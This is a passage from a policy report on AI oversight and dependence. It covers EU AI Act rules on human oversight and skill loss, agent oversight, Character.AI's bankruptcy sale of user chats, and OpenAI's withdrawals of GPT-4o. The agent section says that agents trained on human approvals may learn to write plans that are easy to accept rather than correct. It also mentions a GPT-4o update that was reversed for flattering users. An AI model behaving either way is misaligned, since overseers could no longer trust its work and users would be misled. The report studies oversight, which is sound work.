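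*Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output, and disregard, override or stop it. Oversight is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the article doesn't mention preserving the overseer's skills.

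The provider must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility for this bias unevenly between providers and deployers, the organisations that use the systems. The chess trial suggested that awareness may not be enough.

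The Act's strictest oversight rule covers systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. This prevents one overseer from copying the other, but both still start from the AI's suggestion.

Article 26 covers deployers, which include employers. They must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must also assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*.

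None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up the national bodies that will check compliance.

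### Whether employers must maintain unaided skill

Suppose a company uses AI to rank job applicants, and three recruiters oversee it. They are trained on the system and can reject any ranking, but for five years they haven't assessed an application without first seeing the AI's ranking. Would the company be breaking the law once the duties start to apply?

The EU's human oversight rule probably does not require people to practise without the AI. Neither article mentions such practice, and neither sets a test of unaided performance or an interval between tests. Article 26 also leaves employers free to organise their own resources when they put oversight into effect.

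The best argument for an implied duty rests on the word "competence". The recruiters must be competent whenever they oversee the system, not only when they are appointed. If they can no longer recognise a good application unaided, they can't judge when to overrule a ranking. A court might accept this argument. But the employer could reply that the recruiters need only understand the AI system and its known weaknesses, and the text doesn't clearly rule out that reading.

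A provider could create a clearer duty through its instructions, since deployers have to follow them. The instructions could require overseers to assess a random sample of applications each month before seeing the rankings. Few providers would want to make their product more burdensome to use than a competitor's, so this would work better if the technical standards included the requirement for all providers. Those standards are late, so there is still some time to add it.

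The Act's separate duty on AI literacy is unlikely to fill the gap. Until July, providers and deployers had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since then, they have only had to take measures to support it. Even under the old wording, staff could have understood AI well and still lost the skills of their own job.

| | US simulator rule | FAA advice on ordinary flights | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 |
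|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | Airlines and pilots | Airlines | AI providers and the organisations using the systems |
| What they should do | Practise set manoeuvres by hand | Let pilots fly by hand when it is safe | Make sure a competent person can intervene |
| How often people practise | Every 24 or 36 months | Periodically, with no quota | Not specified |
| Legally binding | Yes | No | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 |

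The right to override an AI doesn't ensure that people keep practising the skills they need to work without it. The doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study could ignore any of the AI's marks, but their detection rate without the AI still fell.

### What airlines have that offices lack

The FAA can enforce manual flying practice because it controls who may fly. Recruiters and insurance staff usually have no comparable licence, but doctors and lawyers do, so their professional regulators could require them to practise working without AI before any change in AI law.

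A company can test its staff without a simulator by giving them last year's files with the AI's output removed. Scoring the results is harder. Casner and colleagues could count an error whenever a pilot strayed too far from an assigned altitude. A hospital can score doctors on old scans if it knows which patients turned out to have cancer. But a company seldom learns how the applicants it rejected would have done in the job, so it can't easily tell whether a recruiter's unaided choices are good.

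Office staff may also not know when to take over. Many cockpit failures set off a warning, but when an AI misjudges an applicant, its ranking can look like any other. Staff are then in much the same position as Casner's pilots after the researchers disabled the warnings. Staff therefore need practice in spotting errors as well as in doing the work.

Aviation and hiring also differ in who is harmed by mistakes. A crash can kill the pilots along with the passengers and ruin the airline, so all of them have reason to value practice. The simulator rule applies to every US airline, so none can undercut the others by skipping it. When a hiring tool wrongly rejects someone, most of the harm falls on that applicant, while the employer pays for any practice its recruiters do. An employer focused on the short term has little reason to pay for it. Practice also adds less time on an ordinary flight than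 in an office, because landing by hand on a clear day takes about as long as landing with the autopilot, while writing a report without AI may take hours longer.

Many office workers need unaided skill less than pilots do. If an aircraft's automation fails, a pilot has to take over immediately, but an insurer can often leave a claim until the AI is working again. A legal duty to practise is easiest to justify where delay is dangerous and the staff are the only backup, as in emergency medicine or running a power grid.

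Elsewhere, the reason to preserve a skill may be that the worker wants to keep it. A law could then give workers a right to some unaided practice without requiring them to take it. The FAA's advice already lets the captain decide whether to practise on ordinary flights, whereas the AI Act leaves decisions about practice to the employer.

### Overseeing AI agents

Intervening becomes harder with AI agents, which carry out many steps of a task without waiting for instructions. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who approve an agent's work do less of the searching, comparing and reasoning they would otherwise learn from. Agents may also ask for approval so often that people stop reading what they approve. If a developer then trains the agent on those approvals, it may learn to write plans that are easy to accept rather than right, which would weaken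 people's checking further.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Mitchell and colleagues, reports no experiment. Some of its evidence on skill loss comes from people using other kinds of AI, such as the hospital staff whose intuition was "rusting". Its evidence on agents is more about how people check them now. It cites a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. People might take these shortcuts because they are in a hurry, even if their skills have not declined. To show that overseeing agents weakens the skills needed for it, researchers would have to test the same overseers before and after months of this work. For now, the claim is a plausible extension of Bainbridge's argument.

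Mitchell and colleagues propose that organisations have overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI, or rotate them between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. Overseers could also record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. An organisation could plant known errors in the agent's output to test whether overseers are still checking properly, and give anyone who misses them a break or more training.

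Planted errors would partly make up for the missing warnings, but Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that they are also a form of workplace surveillance, and employers could use the results to judge people's performance. Some pilots already avoid flying by hand because they fear that this kind of monitoring will flag their flight data. An employer could reduce the fear by keeping practice results out of appraisals and letting people repeat an exercise they fail, while limiting which high-stakes cases they oversee until they pass.

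Overseers may not realistically be able to practise the whole task when an agent does in an afternoon what would take a person weeks. They could still practise parts of it, such as predicting what a change to a program will do or tracing the cause of a failure. But if the agent is much better at the task, even well-practised overseers may make the results worse when they replace its decisions with their own.

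Stopping an agent often takes less skill than doing its work. Someone who could not rebuild a customer database may still recognise that an agent is about to delete it, provided the agent has to ask for approval first and they read the request.

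## Character.AI's bankruptcy and what it takes to leave an AI service

People who keep all their skills may still find it hard to leave an AI service. The provider may hold years of their conversations, they may feel attached to the AI, or their employer may expect them to use it. The provider can also end the service. Character.AI's users faced that prospect when the company went bankrupt in October 2026, and OpenAI twice withdrew its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT users.

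### The bankruptcy

Character.AI lets people create chatbot characters with distinct personalities and talk to characters that others have made. KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* reports that roughly 12 million people use the platform each month, including at least 2 million children. According to the company's legal filings, they spend an average of about two hours a day on it.

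Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October under Chapter 11, which lets a US company deal with its debts under court supervision and sell its assets. Families had sued it over children's suicides and self-harm, and 46 states and territories were investigating it. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed legal costs, the struggle to become profitable, and investors' worries about the lawsuits. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company told users that it would keep the service running for now but would wind it down if nobody made a suitable offer. It also reminded them that they could export their data or delete their accounts.

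Disney offered $20 million to license some of Character.AI's technology, but not users' chats. In mid-November a new company, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, agreed to pay $10 million for the platform unless someone bid more. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that this deal needed a court order allowing the chats to move without further consent from users.

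On 23 November, the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the plan to auction users' private chats. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) sets out their case. The sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Some users had discussed self-harm or eating disorders with characters posing as therapists. Character.AI had told users, "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." Under the proposed terms, the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honour requests to delete data, and could resell the data.

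The company argued that its privacy policy already permitted the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, had joined many of the states in asking for an ombudsman to advise the court on privacy. On 30 October the judge encouraged the company to consider one but did not require it.

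Smirks and Pangs won the December auction with a bid of over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said the buyer would keep the platform running and users' information would transfer with the platform, so users could keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. The sale excludes the accounts and data of under-18s. As of 5 December, the court had not ruled but was due to hear the case on 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete the sale around the end of the month.

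These terms protect either a user's privacy or their access, but not both. Adults can keep their characters because their data goes to a company they didn't choose. The buyer doesn't get under-18s' data, but those users will presumably lose their accounts. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* reports that Character.AI had already withdrawn open-ended conversations from minors in 2025. An adult who objects to the sale can export their chats and delete their account before it goes through, but they will keep only a transcript and can no longer talk to the character.

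Calibrated reliance would not have changed any of this. A user might have known exactly how far to trust every reply, but could not have learned from the replies whether the company could pay its lawyers. Calibration could also extend to trust in the provider. An attentive user would have heard about the lawsuits and might have saved copies of important chats. That would have been sensible, but it would not have kept a character running or given the user any say over the buyer.

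### OpenAI's withdrawals of GPT-4o

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. People protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that its newer models now offered more warmth and more ways to adjust their style, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates how many people wanted the model, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying users, who had to select it themselves. ChatGPT also has hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1% is several hundred thousand people.

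Ordinary users had 15 days' notice before OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Businesses and universities had about nine weeks, until 3 April, to keep using it in custom versions of ChatGPT they had built on it, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Programmers can still use a version from November 2024 through OpenAI's developer interface. But OpenAI removed the later version, which people had been talking to in ChatGPT, from that interface four days after it left ChatGPT.

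While GPT-4o was still available, OpenAI also changed when users got it. In September 2025 the company confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a conversation about a sensitive or emotional topic, whichever model the user had picked. This made calibration harder, because someone who had learned when to trust GPT-4o could no longer be sure it was answering.

OpenAI had safety reasons for preferring GPT-5 to GPT-4o. In April 2025 it had reversed an update that made GPT-4o too flattering, and it presented GPT-5 as less likely to encourage "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance". If a model wins people's affection partly by flattering them, their wish to keep it is weaker evidence that keeping it would be good for them. That is a reason to help people move away from the model gradually, but it doesn't justify removing it overnight, as OpenAI did the first time.

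### How attached users responded

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English-language #Keep4o posts from the nine days around GPT-4o's first withdrawal. About 13% described depending on the model for work or other practical tasks, 27% described an emotional attachment, and 6% described both. Well over half fitted none of the study's categories.

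People who used GPT-4o for work had spent time learning its quirks and building routines around its output. One called its removal without notice "a huge blow to business". Users who were attached to it wrote about grief. Some believed their named characters could not exist on another model, and one explained, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning and asked to be able to choose the earlier model again.

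Lai also tested whether losing the choice made people protest in terms of rights. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 28% also used the language of rights or consent, compared with 15% of the others. The share was 52% among posts with words such as "forced", but there were only 31 of these. The result is less informative than it looks because complaining about a lost choice is nearly the same as claiming a right to choose. Mentions of lost choice had no clear link with expressions of grief.

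Few of the posts described moving to another service. Lai argues that these users tied the companion's identity to OpenAI's model, so recreating it elsewhere made no sense to them and they could only protest. Lai calls this "platform-bound companionship". The sample may exaggerate how common this is. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who had quietly switched to a rival had little reason to post under a hashtag demanding GPT-4o's return.

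Wu followed the movement for longer, using a language model to sort 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Many users objected that the newer models did not adequately replace the one they had lost, and Wu concludes that a newer version may fail to replace the old one for the person using it. These posts too came from people who wanted GPT-4o back, so we can't tell from them how common the problem was.

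Smaller services have ended similar relationships. Lai describes a study by Banks of people whose companion app, Soulmate, shut down. Users who thought of their companion as portable, like an idea or a body of data, sometimes tried to recreate it on another service, while those who thought it existed only in that app mourned it as a death. Users of Replika, another companion app, felt grief and betrayal in 2023 when the company removed erotic role-play, although the app kept running. How hard it is to leave a companion therefore depends partly on what the user believes it is, and no rule on data transfer can change that.

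### The costs of leaving

The users in Lai's and Wu's studies wanted to stay with one model. Other people may want to change provider or stop using AI altogether, which involve different difficulties.

| Cost | Changing provider | Doing without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Skills the person no longer has | Low, since the new AI does the same work | High |
| History and memory held by the provider | High if the new service can't use them | Lower, though the person may need the records |
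| Emotional attachment | High if it is to one character or model | High |
| A workplace that assumes AI use | Low if the employer allows a choice of tools, otherwise high | High |
| Knowledge of where a particular AI goes wrong | Lost, and slow to rebuild | No longer needed |

Someone whose trust in an AI is perfectly accurate could still face all of these obstacles to leaving it. They may have lost skills by relying on its answers, even if they accepted only correct ones. They may have stored more with the provider than other people did because they knew the AI was good. They may miss a companion even though they know it is a program that sometimes invents things. Their calibration also has no effect on what an employer expects.

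The last row affects calibrated users most, because calibration is partly knowledge of one product, and the provider can make that knowledge obsolete without their consent. Suppose an accountant has learned over two years that her AI is reliable on payroll but confuses two kinds of tax relief. When the provider replaces the model, she has to learn where the new one fails, and until she does, she will accept some wrong answers and reject some right ones. A colleague who accepted everything the old model produced has no such knowledge to lose.

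### Taking the history along

Of the barriers to leaving, stored history is the easiest to lower. ChatGPT users can download a file of their conversations, and OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* describes a viewer for searching them. Meta offers a similar export from its AI app. But a copy doesn't let someone pick up where they left off. OpenAI's *Exporting data from a ChatGPT Edu workspace*, written for people leaving a university account, warns that uploading the file to a personal account does not recreate the old chats. Moving chats to a competitor is unlikely to be easier than moving them between two accounts with the same company.

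Employees who change jobs may not be able to take a copy of their AI chats. On Claude's business plans, Anthropic lets members export their own chats only after an owner of the organisation's account enables this. Employers have legitimate reasons for this control, since the chats may contain clients' secrets. But a departing worker may lose years of instructions and examples that made the AI useful.

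Some AI companies have built tools for importing memory from a competitor. Anthropic lets people prompt their old chatbot to list what it has stored about them, then paste the list into Claude. This could save users from explaining their job and preferences again. But the list may be incomplete or wrong, and the new model may behave quite differently with the same information. The transfer would do little for someone who believes that Rui exists only on GPT-4o.

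### What European law requires

The European Union has the most developed rules on moving data between digital services, but it wrote them before chatbots were widespread or with other services in mind.

| Measure | What it covers | Does it apply to chatbots now? |
|---|---|---|
| Data portability under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | A machine-readable copy of the personal data someone has given a provider | Yes, for people in the EU |
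| Data portability under the Digital Markets Act | Continuous, real-time access to one's data on certain services of very large platforms | Only if the European Commission designates a chatbot, which it did not do in its 2023 and 2024 decisions |
| Switching rules in the Data Act | Moving from one cloud service to another | Since September 2025, where an AI service counts as a cloud service, which is uncertain for consumer chatbots |

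The GDPR is the only one of the three that clearly covers an ordinary chatbot user. Regulators interpret its right to data portability as covering what a person typed and records of what they did, but not what the provider inferred about them. A chatbot's memory of someone contains both kinds of data. A user has a good claim to a note that she has two children if she told the chatbot so, but the right may not cover its inference that she prefers blunt advice. The GDPR also lets people have their data sent directly to another provider where this is technically feasible, but it doesn't require companies to make their systems compatible, so the new provider may not be able to make use of the file.

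The Digital Markets Act would give users more, because they could keep a second service up to date while still using the first. Its list of covered services includes virtual assistants but not chatbots as such. The Act can already make it easier to replace a phone's built-in assistant, because it requires Apple and Google to let rival services use phone features that their own services use.

The Data Act's rules are most useful to companies. A cloud provider can't demand more than two months' notice from a customer who wants to switch, must help with the move, and from January 2027 can't charge for it. A firm that has built its customer service on a provider's AI might well benefit. The rules would help it move its data, but its staff would still have to learn how the new model fails.

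None of these rules would have kept a Character.AI character available. The bankruptcy also involved a US company and mostly US accounts, so the people with the most at stake had to rely on the company's export tool and on state officials objecting in court. KQED reported the company's failure two days after the filing, so users at least had several weeks to save their chats.

### Notice periods and models that can't be withdrawn

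A longer notice period would help people who need time to move files, test a replacement or say goodbye to a companion. Companies mostly set these periods themselves. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* lets organisations whose work depends on older models keep using them for a limited transition period. There is no obvious reason why an individual whose business depends on one of these models needs less time.

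Under a 2019 EU directive on digital content and services, which covers chatbots, a company that makes a service significantly worse for consumers has to tell them reasonably in advance, and they can cancel free of charge within 30 days. But the right to cancel is of little use to people who want to keep using the service.

Lai suggests that companies plan for retiring a model, such as by offering archives, optional access to the old model, or ways to carry parts of a relationship over to the new one. Keeping every old model available indefinitely would be expensive, and some old models are less safe. A company could instead keep the old model available for a fixed period, perhaps six months, and show users how the new model responds differently to their past requests. This would also help calibrated users relearn where the AI fails.

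Open-weight models offer stronger protection. Their developers publish the trained model, so anyone with suitable computers can run it, and nobody can withdraw the copies. Someone who builds a companion or a business process on such a model can keep it unchanged if the developer goes bankrupt. Most people would need a hosting company to run a large model for them, but they could change hosts and keep the same model, so what they had learned about its faults would still apply. GPT-4o was never open-weight, so its users had no such option. The drawback is that a developer who discovers that an open-weight model encourages delusions can't recall it.

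### Changing provider and doing without AI

In a made-up example, a freelance translator would need 20 hours to move to a rival AI service, including the time to learn its faults. She values her time at $30 an hour, so moving costs her $600. If she plans to use AI for two more years, her provider can charge up to $25 a month more than an equally good rival before switching is worthwhile for her. If better import tools cut the move to five hours, that falls to about $6 a month.

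Suppose that working without any AI would take her ten extra hours a week, at a cost of $300. The import tools don't reduce that cost. They may increase it over time, because people who can switch services easily have less reason to worry about relying on AI and may hand over more of their work.

For many purposes, being able to change provider is enough. Most people can't make their own clothes, but they don't depend on any one shop. The translator who can switch providers in an afternoon is fairly safe from a price rise or a bankruptcy at one company, even if she can no longer translate unaided. This is the best argument that people can lose a skill without losing their independence, and it gets stronger as more good models compete.

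Competition among providers doesn't protect her when they all change in the same way. They might all raise prices because computing power has become scarce, or all stop offering legal translation because of a new liability rule. Her ability to do the work herself would matter then. Two weeks' notice is plenty of time to transfer files, but it wouldn't help someone who needed a year of practice before she could work without the service. An open-weight model would protect her from some of these changes, but not from a shortage of computers to run it on.

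Competition also doesn't help someone who wants to use less AI. A person who spends two hours a day with an AI companion and wishes they didn't may find a rival's companion just as absorbing. They might need a daily limit that they set in advance, or other people to spend the time with, but companies that compete for users' attention have little reason to provide either.

Workers usually need their employer's agreement to stop using an AI. In the hospital that used AI to plan radiation treatment, switching to another company's AI would not have made managers more supportive of manual practice. A dosimetrist there could avoid the AI only by persuading the hospital to accept slower work or by finding a hospital that still planned by hand. Portability rules don't help workers do either, but a collective agreement could help by setting aside hours for work without AI and adjusting targets to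 match.
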